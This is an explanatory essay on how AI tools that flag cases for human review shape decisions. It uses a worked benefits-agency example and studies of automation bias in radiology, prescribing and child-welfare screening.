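# How AI tools that flag patterns and anomalies for human review influence the decisions people make

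## What does a flagging tool do, and what is left for the person to decide?

A flagging tool is a computer system that searches a large number of cases and marks, ranks or summarises some of them for a reviewer, the person with the authority to make the decision. Hospitals use such tools to pick out scans that may show disease, benefit agencies to pick out claims that look wrong, employers to sort job applications, and border services to choose which parcels to open. The reviewers in these cases are radiologists, caseworkers, recruiters and customs officers.

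A person still formally decides whether to refuse a benefit or admit a patient, but the flagging tool affects which cases that person reviews and what they know or suspect on opening each one. How much this matters depends on what the tool does at each step and on the kinds of mistake it makes.

### From data to decision

Suppose a public agency receives 10,000 benefit claims in a month. Some contain an error, such as a wrong income figure or a missing dependant. The agency doesn't have the staff to check every claim, so it buys a flagging tool.

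The tool first gathers data on each claim, such as what the claimant put on the form, what the employer reported, and perhaps earlier claims from the same address. Somebody chose those sources, and the tool can't detect an error that only another record would reveal. It then computes a score from the data. In some tools the score measures how closely a claim resembles past claims that turned out to be wrong. In others it measures how far the claim departs from ordinary claims, an approach engineers call anomaly detection. The two methods can score the same claim very differently, because an unusual claim may be correct and a common mistake won't look unusual.

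Before the tool can flag cases, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which it flags a case. Some agencies instead ask for a list ranked from highest score to lowest, and staff work down it until they run out of time. In practice, the threshold is then the score at which they stop.

The flag then appears on a caseworker's screen, sometimes with the score, a reason or a short summary. The caseworker opens the file, weighs the evidence, maybe phones the claimant, and decides whether to pay, correct or refuse the claim. The agency records the decision and may later use those records to retrain the tool. If staff check only flagged claims, the records will mostly contain errors of the kind the tool already finds. This creates a feedback loop, in which the tool's flags determine which data people collect and therefore what the tool learns next.

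### Flagging, recommending and acting

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over from a person into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so calling a system "automated" tells you little unless you know which stages are automated and to what degree.

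In the benefits agency, a flagging tool does most of the acquiring and analysing. If it also displays "suspend payment pending inquiry", it is recommending a decision, which is the third stage. If it suspends the payment by itself and leaves the claimant to complain, it covers all four stages.

Analysing and selecting are harder to separate than the scheme suggests. A flag doesn't decide whether to pay, but unless someone intervenes, it determines which files a caseworker opens today, and that is a kind of decision about what gets attention. Parasuraman and colleagues gave a related reason for choosing carefully what to automate: automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

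### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 claims are wrong. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the problem the tool looks for, is then 2%. The tool flags 400 claims, and 140 of those are actually wrong.

Two ratios measure the tool's performance. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the problem, here 140 out of 400, or 35%. Recall is the share of all real problems that the tool flags, here 140 out of 200, or 70%. The other 260 flagged claims have no errors, while 60 of the 9,600 unflagged claims contain errors.

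A precision of 35% means that about one flagged file in three contains an error. A caseworker who opened files at random would find an error in only one out of fifty, so the flags help staff find far more errors per hour. But a flagged claim is still more likely to be right than wrong, which is easy to forget when the file arrives with a warning on it.

Accuracy, the share of all claims that the tool sorts correctly, is nearly useless as a measure here because a tool that never flagged anything would score 98%. This tool scores 96.8%, sorting 9,680 of the 10,000 claims correctly (the 140 errors it flags plus the 9,540 correct claims it leaves alone).

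Precision also depends on the base rate of errors. Suppose the same tool is used in a district where only 50 claims in 10,000 are wrong, and it still catches 70% of errors and flags about 2.7% of correct claims. It will catch 35 errors and raise about 264 false flags, so its precision drops to roughly 12% even though the software hasn't changed. A precision figure measured in one population can therefore be badly wrong for another.

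This table shows the effect of moving the threshold. Its top and bottom rows are invented, like the rest of the example, but their pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Errors caught | Correct claims flagged | Errors missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 90 | 60 | 110 | 60% | 45% |
| Middle | 400 | 140 | 260 | 60 | 35% | 70% |
| Low | 1,000 | 180 | 820 | 20 | 18% | 90% |

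Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls, because the newly flagged claims have weaker scores. Reviewers also have to check more files to find each additional error. Going from the high threshold to the middle one adds 250 files and finds 50 more errors, or five files per error. Going from the middle to the low one adds 600 files and finds 40 more errors, or fifteen files per error.

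No threshold eliminates both kinds of mistake. To reduce both, the agency needs a better score, which usually means better data. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. A claimant whose correct claim is flagged may wait weeks for money. A missed error might be an overpayment that the agency later demands back, or an underpayment that nobody ever notices. The software provides no basis for weighing these harms against each other, so setting the threshold is a policy choice even when a technician does it. In practice, the threshold probably often depends on staffing by default. If caseworkers can open 400 files a month, it ends up wherever it flags 400.

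### The reviewer's share of the work

At the middle threshold, the caseworker has 400 flagged files and must use judgement to separate the 140 wrong claims from the 260 correct ones. For most of the files, the right decision is to dismiss the flag.

The caseworker usually has authority over the other 9,600 claims too, and could open any of them. But only one in 160 of those claims contains an error, and nothing on the screen shows which ones. People are bad at sustaining the kind of attention needed to find them.

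In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, made the classic argument that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them, as intended. The usual approach automates the routine work and leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so the operator mostly watches for something that seldom happens. Passages quoted in a later blog review, *Ironies of automation* (2020), show that she relied on vigilance experiments Mackworth published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens.

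Her second point is that operators need more skill than before but have fewer chances to build it. They learn a process by running it and seeing the results, so those who only watch get less of the practice they'd need when something unusual occurs.

The concern about vigilance in control rooms also applies to unflagged claims in a benefits office, even though there is no risk of an explosion and a caseworker can put a file down and come back to it. The concern about skill may apply too, because a caseworker who has opened only flagged files for five years has seen few ordinary claims to compare them with.

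### Automation bias and its two errors

The term "automation bias", meaning the tendency to rely on an automated output in place of one's own search and judgement, comes from aviation, where flight computers took over navigation and fault detection while pilots stayed responsible for the aircraft. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in cockpits with computerised displays, and designed some situations so that the automation could mislead them. They described the bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Researchers on AI policy have since adopted the term. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) stresses over-reliance that persists even when other information contradicts the system, and applies the idea to organisations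 as well as individuals.

The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a flag or recommendation that is wrong, such as when a caseworker refuses one of the 260 correct claims because the tool flagged it. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it.

The tool missed the 60 errors in the unflagged claims, but they count as omission errors by the staff only if someone would have caught them without the tool. Checking 400 claims at random would have turned up two or three of the 60, while experienced caseworkers following their own hunches might have found many more. Measuring the tool's effect on omissions requires comparing reviews of the same claims with and without it.

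Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report on a research programme for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment with that design. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they also watched gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, 100 events called for them to press a button. Half the students had an automated aid that prompted them when an event occurred. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and other instruments were always right. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. (They also obeyed most of the aid's wrong prompts, but experiments on wrong flags are a literature of their own.)

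In the same experiment, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, because the prompts helped on the many events where the aid worked. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. An inflated opinion of the aid therefore can't be the whole explanation for the misses, and it seems more likely that the students had stopped looking as hard.

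The participants were students earning course credit, an event came up roughly every forty seconds, and missing one harmed nobody. A caseworker has more time and more at stake, so we can infer little about the size of the effect in a benefits office. But the comparison was well controlled, which gives good reason to expect an effect in the same direction wherever people have come to rely on prompts.

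Because the aid helped on balance, appropriate reliance is a better goal than less reliance overall. Appropriate reliance means following the tool where it is right and overriding it where it is wrong. Besides automation bias, one obstacle to this is anchoring, which means adjusting too little from the first value or opinion one sees. A caseworker who reads "risk: 87" before opening a file may examine the file thoroughly and still settle on an estimate too close to 87.

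### What Canada's register contains

It's hard to say how common this arrangement is, because few governments list the tools they run. The cities of Amsterdam and Helsinki were early exceptions. Canada's federal government published a register of its AI systems in November 2025. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Government of Canada, 2025) presents the register as a step towards public trust.

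Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed the complete register, which lists 409 systems from 42 of the government's more than 200 federal bodies. They counted what the standard fields contained, then coded the written descriptions using a framework that covers the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and staff discretion. One author did the first round of coding, and all four settled disagreements by discussion. In line with guidelines for this type of research, they did not calculate how often independent coders would agree. The counts are therefore more reliable than the categories, which depend on one team's interpretation.

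By those counts, 86.3% of the systems are for government employees, and a small share are for the public or a mixed audience. About 44% were still in development and 39% were in production. About a fifth (21.4%) use personal information, and 24.4% of the entries don't specify their data practices.

Many entries describe systems that flag anomalies or patterns. In the researchers' words, "these systems do not decide outcomes; instead, they decide what deserves attention". They give no number for this group, so "many" is as precise as the finding gets. Their examples are concrete enough:

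- The Canada Revenue Agency has an anomaly detection system that looks for fraudulent transactions in billions of historical records and user access logs.
- The border agency scores the risk of low-value courier packages. Another of its tools, Security Screening Automation, marks "pre-determined areas of concern" for officers who make the final decision.
- The employment department has a tool for unemployment insurance that finds cases where a recalculation would change nothing, which amounts to flagging what staff can skip.

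Das and colleagues class Security Screening Automation as "prescriptive", a category that includes systems that route or triage cases as well as those that recommend an action. In the four-stage model, the system would probably belong to the analysis stage. This disagreement is a real example of the blurred boundary described earlier.

The study covers only descriptions of these systems, and the researchers did not watch anyone use them. The register does not list Chinook by name, although the tool has a documented role in processing Canadian visa applications. The entries also give little detail about the reviewer's part in the process. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search produces ranked matches and security flags for travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. Its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the results,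 so a reader can't tell whether a flag is advice, a mandatory trigger for screening, or something officers treat as a rule of thumb.

A second version of the register is due by the end of 2026, and the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* recorded "substantial progress" in June. The plan promises information on training data, quality assurance, accountability and bias, but does not mention what staff do with a flag.

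## How can a tool that decides nothing change what gets decided?

Suppose the caseworkers in the benefits agency open all 400 flagged files, ignore the warning on the screen, weigh the evidence and reach the right decision every time. The agency's choice of tool can still determine who gets more money and who gets less.

### Two tools with the same precision and recall

Suppose 100 of the 200 wrong claims would lead to overpayments and the other 100 to underpayments. The agency can buy tool A or tool B. Each flags 400 claims and catches 140 errors, but not the same 140.

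| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments caught | 90 | 50 |
| Underpayments caught | 50 | 90 |
| Correct claims flagged | 260 | 260 |
| Precision | 35% | 35% |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| Overpayments missed | 10 | 50 |
| Underpayments missed | 50 | 10 |

If each error is worth $100 a month, staff using tool A cut some payments by a total of $9,000 a month and raise others by $5,000, so the agency saves $4,000. With tool B, they cut $5,000 and raise $9,000, so the agency pays out $4,000 more. The choice of tool changes the result for at least 80 claimants: 40 whose overpayment only tool A catches, and 40 whose underpayment only tool B catches.

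An inspector who reread all 400 files would find nothing wrong under either tool. Precision and recall wouldn't reveal the difference either, because both ratios treat all errors the same, regardless of who gains from them. Calculating recall separately for each kind of error would show the difference (90% and 50% for tool A, 50% and 90% for tool B), but someone would have to think of that split among many others, such as by district or household type.

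The example assumes that nobody corrects the errors the tool misses. If 40 of the 50 underpaid claimants missed by tool A noticed and complained, the two tools would leave the same number of people underpaid. Some probably would complain, but a claimant who doesn't know the rules well enough to spot a missing allowance can't, and an overpaid claimant has little reason to.

### Who sets the outcome

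Tool A's lean towards overpayments could easily arise without anyone intending it. Employers' wage reports reveal income that a claimant left out, which usually means an overpayment. An underpayment caused by a missing dependant might show up only in school or health records. An agency that has wage reports but no school records will tend to end up with something like tool A. The same could happen if the agency trained the tool on old investigations in which investigators had mostly looked for fraud, because most of the cases marked "wrong" in the training data would then be overpayments.

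Ji (2026) argues more generally in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that authority over a decision often begins before anyone decides, when designers turn need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. The paper is a philosophical preprint with no measured case, and it focuses mainly on the person subject to the decision. Still, its argument is enough to support the benefits example, where whoever defines an anomaly partly defines whose problem will get a caseworker's attention.

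The threshold and the staffing budget can also change the mix of errors that staff correct, as well as the number. At the high threshold in the earlier table, the agency opened 150 files and found 90 errors. Suppose tool A scores most overpayments higher than most underpayments, so that 75 of those errors are overpayments and 15 are underpayments. If a hiring freeze reduces the number of files the agency can open from 400 to 150, staff will correct 15 fewer overpayments and 35 fewer underpayments. Underpayments will fall from 36% of all corrections to 17%, though the finance department that imposed the freeze may never have considered underpaid claimants.

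A threshold may also affect how people respond to the flags they do see. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a judge with limited capacity who becomes less likely to follow the tool on the next case as the share of "high risk" predictions she has already seen rises. In this model, lowering the threshold adds flags and makes the judge less likely to follow each one. The model is based on findings from psychology and economics, and the paper explores it by simulation, using data from an experiment with a single judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. The effect is a plausible hypothesis about behaviour rather than a field measurement.

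### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board but often have little influence over it, and the board may in turn approve whatever the executives propose.

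In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike at first. Either can put in effort to learn what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because some projects are disastrous and she can't tell which. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected benefit is

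E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value to her of her favourite project and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from his. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. If she learns the facts 10% of the time and he learns them 90% of the time, he effectively decides in 81% of cases, although she could overrule him in every one.

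The formula also shows why she would let this happen. She gains (1 − αe) × B by being informed, and this shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or his interests come closer to hers, so a sensible superior checks him less. She also checks less when she has too much to do, and Aghion and Tirole note that an overloaded superior ends up endorsing many projects she wouldn't have chosen.

The caseworker has formal authority over all 10,000 claims. She reads the evidence for the 400 that the tool flags, so she also has real authority over those. She approves payment on the other 9,600 without looking at them, which is more reasonable the better the tool is. Control over those 9,600 claims has passed to the people who chose the tool's data and threshold, even though they know nothing about any individual claimant.

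The model only partly fits a flagging tool. The subordinate's favourite project may differ from his superior's because he has private interests, such as an easier workload or a better career. Software has no such interests, but its criterion can still differ from the reviewer's, as tool A's does if the reviewer cares equally about both kinds of error. α can measure that gap just as well.

The other mismatch makes matters worse for the reviewer. In the original theory, a superior who interferes less loses control, but her subordinate works harder to find good projects because he expects to get his way. Aghion and Tirole therefore find that overload can help or hurt her. A tool doesn't become more accurate when the reviewer stops checking it, so she saves time but gets no extra effort to compensate for her loss of control.

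### Keeping a matter off the agenda

Political scientists faced a similar problem around 1960, when they tried to find out who held power in American cities. In *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Robert Dahl used a rough test of a person's influence, which was how often that person got an important policy started or vetoed someone else's.

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this test captures only one kind of power. A group can also sustain values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues from ever coming up for decision. When this works best, they argued, it leaves no trace in any particular decision. For example, a citizens' commission that advised New Haven's mayor neither initiated nor vetoed any proposals, and Dahl concluded that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the record would be the same if the commission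 were so powerful that the mayor proposed only what it would accept.

Anyone who evaluates a flagging tool by reviewing the decisions on flagged files is using Dahl's test. If the caseworkers make no mistakes, the tool will appear to have no influence, because every decision follows from the evidence in the file. Nobody really decided anything about the 50 underpayments that tool A missed, so the review leaves them out.

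Dahl answered this criticism by arguing that nobody can confirm a claim about hidden power without examining concrete decisions. That is a serious difficulty in city politics, because there's no list of the issues that people never raised. It is much less of a problem with flagging tools, because the 9,600 unflagged claims are all on file, and staff can check a sample of them.

People can also control an agenda without fully intending to. Bachrach and Baratz criticised Dahl for looking only for a conscious cabal, and described a subtler domination by people who don't realise they dominate because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. An agency that has always used wage reports and never asked what they leave out fits that description fairly well.

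### The prosecutor and the judge

So far the selection could be accidental. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses an example about a prosecutor and a judge to show how far someone who chooses information on purpose could influence a reader's decision, if they had to be truthful and the reader was perfectly rational.

The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He designs the investigation by choosing which tests to order and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

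Take 100 defendants. With no investigation, the judge acquits all of them, because each is more likely innocent than guilty. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can do better with a less informative one. He designs it so that it implicates every guilty defendant and also some fraction x of the innocent ones. When the report implicates a defendant, the probability of guilt is

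0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The judge convicts an implicated defendant if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. If x is the share of innocent defendants the investigation implicates, this requires 0.7x to be no more than 0.3, so x can be as large as 3/7. At that value, the investigation implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30. The judge convicts 60 people out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

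No other design gets more convictions, because only 30 defendants are guilty and at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, or she would be better off acquitting.

The investigation doesn't make the judge right more often. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70. But her 30 mistakes now send innocent people to prison instead of letting guilty people go free, even though she has reasoned correctly and nobody has lied to her.

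The 60% figure depends on several assumptions. The model assumes that the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, where she is indifferent. This matters little, because the prosecutor could implicate slightly fewer innocent people and get almost the same result. The figure depends heavily on her standard of proof. If she required a 90% probability of guilt, convictions could not exceed 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33%, barely more than the full truth would produce. The model also assumes that the prosecutor knows the share of guilty defendants. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops that assumption and studies a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants and must choose an investigation that works well whatever the true share is.

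The strongest assumption is that the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and can't hide or distort what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow accept that many real persuaders can't commit in this way. They also prove that a sender in their model would do no better under any other rules of communication, so 60% is the most the prosecutor could achieve.

A flagging tool meets the commitment assumption unusually well because it applies a fixed rule to every claim and reports the result. The researchers give the similar example of a rating agency that chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals. In the benefits agency, the model applies most directly to the choice of which files to open. Say a caseworker thinks a file is worth opening if the chance of an error is at least 10%. A designer who wanted staff to open as many files as possible could flag all 200 wrong claims along with 1,800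 correct ones. Exactly 10% of the flagged claims would be wrong, so by her own standard the caseworker would be right to open all 2,000 files.

The comparison with the prosecutor fits less well once the caseworker opens a file. The judge has only the prosecutor's report, while the caseworker can find evidence in the file that the tool's designer didn't select. The 1,800 people with correct claims may wait longer for their money, but they should get it. The comparison fits better when a reviewer sees a score or a summary and has no practical way to check the evidence behind it.

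### Can a sceptical reader force disclosure?

A classic reply to worries about selective information is that a reader who knows the sender's motives can treat silence as bad news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a strong version of this for a buyer and a salesman who may withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them. He credited essentially the same argument to another economist, Sanford Grossman, whose own version also appeared in 1981.

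Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the salesman can prove which it is. If every salesman kept quiet, the buyer would assume the average, 3, so a salesman with a 4 or a 5 would speak up. Only salesmen with a 1, 2 or 3 would then stay quiet. Their average is 2, so the salesman with a 3 would speak up as well. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, and the salesman with a 2 does better by proving it. Only a salesman with a 1 has no reason to speak up, so the buyer can work out the quality even when the salesman is silent. Economists call this unravelling.

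If the proof worked for flagging tools, selective design would be much less worrying, because sceptical caseworkers would force the disclosure of missing information. But the proof assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. In effect, as Milgrom notes, the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains what goes wrong without this. Imagine 100 sellers, half with good products and half with bad, who run a test that is inconclusive one time in five. The 40 sellers with proof of a good product show it. The 40 with proof of a bad product stay silent, as do the 20 with no result, half of whom have good products. Ten of the 60 silent sellers therefore have good products. The buyer is suspicious of silence but can't treat it as proof of a bad product, so sellers of bad products benefit from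 hiding among those with no result. More suspicion doesn't help, because the sellers with inconclusive tests have no evidence to produce.

A caseworker looking at an unflagged claim is in a weaker position than that buyer. The tool may have compared the claim with every available record and found no discrepancy. Or the employer's record may have been missing, the score may have been one point below the threshold, or the claim may contain a type of error that the tool has no data to detect. The claim looks the same on her screen in all four cases, so unless someone has told her what the tool could have found, she can't judge how much the lack of a flag should reassure her.

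Limited reading time causes trouble even for a buyer who can detect every omission. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts. The salesman can then present the most favourable ones, and the buyer, who expects this, assumes that each remaining fact is no better than the worst one he saw. A caseworker with a ranked list can similarly conclude that the files below her stopping point have lower scores. But she learns only about their scores, and if tool A's score takes little account of missing dependants, a low score is poor evidence that none is missing.

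### Scepticism towards software and towards its owners

Unravelling also requires a sender who cares what the reader thinks. The salesman discloses because silence would lose him the sale. A tool with a fixed scoring rule produces the same flags whether or not its readers trust it, though a tool trained on their reactions might not. The buyer also knows that the salesman wants to sell, so missing facts are probably unfavourable. The caseworker can't make a similar inference, because the tool has no motive and a missing flag could as easily hide an overpayment as an underpayment. If she distrusted every unflagged file equally, she would have to open 9,600 files to find 60 errors.

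Unlike the tool, the people who build, sell and buy it have aims, so the models apply to them with fewer adjustments. A finance ministry that wanted savings would prefer tool A, which leaves the agency $8,000 a month better off than tool B. It could truthfully tell parliament that the two tools have identical precision and recall. The ministry would be acting much like the prosecutor, who also chooses what to measure and then reports the result honestly.

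Scepticism can work on people in that position. An agency can ask a vendor for separate recall figures on overpayments and underpayments, and if it knows the vendor has measured both, it should treat a refusal as bad news. But if the vendor might never have measured them, missing figures prove very little. The agency would do better to make the test a condition of purchase, which would also reveal any unintended bias towards catching overpayments.

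## Do people follow a flag that is wrong?

The benefits example has so far assumed that caseworkers judge every flagged file on its evidence, which at the middle threshold means dismissing 260 wrong flags out of 400 each month. If they acted on just one in ten of those wrong flags, 26 people with correct claims would lose money or wait for it each month. Even a weak tendency towards commission errors (acting on a flag that is wrong) would therefore matter, and experiments have often found a strong one. Studies of people doing their real jobs are more reassuring but harder to interpret.

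### Radiologists and a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. They gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

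| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists got two or three of the 12 misleading cases right on average, and very experienced ones got five or six. The inexperienced group was especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which is the same kind of error as a false flag. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group.

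The harm from a wrong suggestion is probably smaller than the table's gap between 80% and 20%. The first column includes whatever help the correct suggestions gave, and Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged they had not measured how the radiologists did without AI. The columns also cover different mammograms, and if the 12 misleading cases were harder to read than the rest, that would account for part of the gap.

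Sánchez's review of research on AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), raises two further problems: the tool was simulated, and it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use.

Researchers choose where a simulated tool goes wrong, but they don't choose the errors real software makes. Real software might fail on blurred or unusual images, where radiologists are also unsure, and they could then defer to it more than they did in the experiment. Or it might make errors that no trained person would accept, and deference could be much lower. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not how often a particular product would do so.

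The error rate affects the inference in a different way. Call the share of wrong suggestions w, the reader's accuracy with a right suggestion a, and accuracy with a wrong one b. Overall accuracy is then

(1 − w) × a + w × b

A tool can help or harm readers who are equally easy to mislead, depending on how often it is wrong. Inexperienced readers score roughly 80% when the suggestion is right (a) and 20% when it is wrong (b). Nobody measured how they would score alone, so the 70% used here is invented. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the last 40 cases, these readers score 62% and would do better without the tool. If 3% are wrong, they score about 78% and the tool helps them. They break even when w, the share of wrong suggestions, is (80 − 70) / (80 − 20), or one in six.

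That calculation treats a and b as fixed, but they probably aren't. A reader whose tool is nearly always right has far fewer chances to become suspicious of it than one who sees a mistake in every third or fourth case. Earlier research on automation has found more over-reliance on highly accurate systems. Radiologists in practice might therefore follow a rare mistake even more readily than those in the experiment followed frequent ones.

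Whether a 30% error rate is high depends on the kind of tool. Software that rates every scan should be right most of the time, but a tool that flags rare problems can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong, as the benefits tool is with 65% of its flags wrong. Sánchez describes a test of a sepsis warning system used in hundreds of American hospitals, in which about 88% of the alerts were false. When so many alerts are false, staff seem more likely to stop paying attention than to believe each one.

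A large Swedish trial called MASAI tested a real AI tool by randomly assigning women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, which is the standard method. In the interim analysis that Sánchez summarises, which covered about 80,000 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group may still have followed some wrong prompts, but if so, they must have avoided roughly as many false alarms in other cases.

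### False alerts about safe medicines

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) included the comparison missing from the mammography experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list of medicines contained one dangerous error and was otherwise safe. For three patients, the system gave a correct alert about the error. For another three, it missed the error and gave a false alert about a safe medicine. For the last three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew that it was not checking.

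Students left out the safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and in 64.3% when a false alert warned them about it. The same students worked under all the conditions, and the researchers assigned scenarios to conditions at random, so the alerts are the only plausible cause of most of that difference.

The instructions told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check in the built-in drug reference, and that they should trust the reference if the two differed. Students could open the reference directly from the alert.

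Some features of the experiment favoured compliance. Students had to give a reason for overriding an alert but not for removing the medicine. The system was described as "highly accurate", although half of the alerts built into the scenarios were false. The students were not confident prescribers, and without alerts they missed the dangerous error about half the time, so trusting a system with a good reputation wasn't foolish. Lyell and colleagues caution that the size of the effect will differ for experienced doctors and real systems.

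Correct alerts also reduced prescribing errors of all kinds by 58.8% compared with no alerts, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. The second figure includes real errors that students missed when the system failed to alert them. Although the students followed some false alerts, they overrode correct ones in 8.3% of scenarios.

General warnings about AI may not do much to stop people from following a wrong flag. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, worked through six cases and could consult a language model. One group received the model's suggestions unaltered, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the cases. Physicians who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately. The training therefore didn't eliminate the effect,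 but the trial can't show whether it reduced it, because every physician had been trained.

### Call workers and a miscalculated score

These simulations put no real patients at risk, and people may be more careful when a mistake could harm someone. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study real decisions made with wrong scores.

Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 they began using a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated chance that a child will be reported again or removed from home. If the removal score is 18 or more for any child in the case, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", although staff can still decline it with a supervisor's approval. For a time, the system miscalculated some of its inputs, mainly by recording zero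 for families that had a history, so some of the scores it showed were wrong.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff saw and did until the end of 2017. The tool influenced decisions. Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they had the tool, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score qualified them for the mandatory label.

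However, staff did not always follow the label. They investigated 66% of all labeled cases. When the label was wrong, they investigated 57% and declined the other 43%, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

Staff were far from following every wrong label, but they followed more than half of them, and 57% isn't much lower than 66%. It's hard to say how many of these investigations the label caused. Most of the miscalculations were small, so many of the wrongly labelled families probably had fairly high scores, and staff might have investigated them without the label.

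Staff were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases displayed as 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. For scores that were too high, the researchers found a clear correction only in the top band. A false flag is a score that is too high, so this weakens the study as evidence against commission errors.

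A "wrong" score here is only one that differs from what the tool would have displayed without the fault, and the correct score may itself misjudge a child's risk. Some independent evidence does support the staff's judgement. When they investigated under-scored cases in the 11-to-15 band, the agency accepted more than half of the families for services, compared with 15% for other cases in that band.

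The same researchers returned to the episode with more robust statistical methods in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They found slight automation bias where declining a case needed approval, but appropriate overrides in most cases. Because this paper studies the same fault in the same county, it is a check on the first analysis rather than a separate confirmation.

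### Reviewers who explain the score away

People can also rely on a tool too little. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to ignore a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes, sometimes despite good evidence that the tool is more accurate than a person. This leads reviewers to dismiss flags that are right.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied these reactions directly in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams access to a new risk score and agreed to record meetings. The researchers analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports.

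The county told teams to discuss a case before looking at its score, and teams sometimes made a game of guessing it. If the score matched their view, they moved on, and the researchers found no instance of anyone criticising a matching score. Teams tended to find scores near the middle of the scale useless, and they usually explained away scores that contradicted their view. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and no statistically significant association between scores and decisions.

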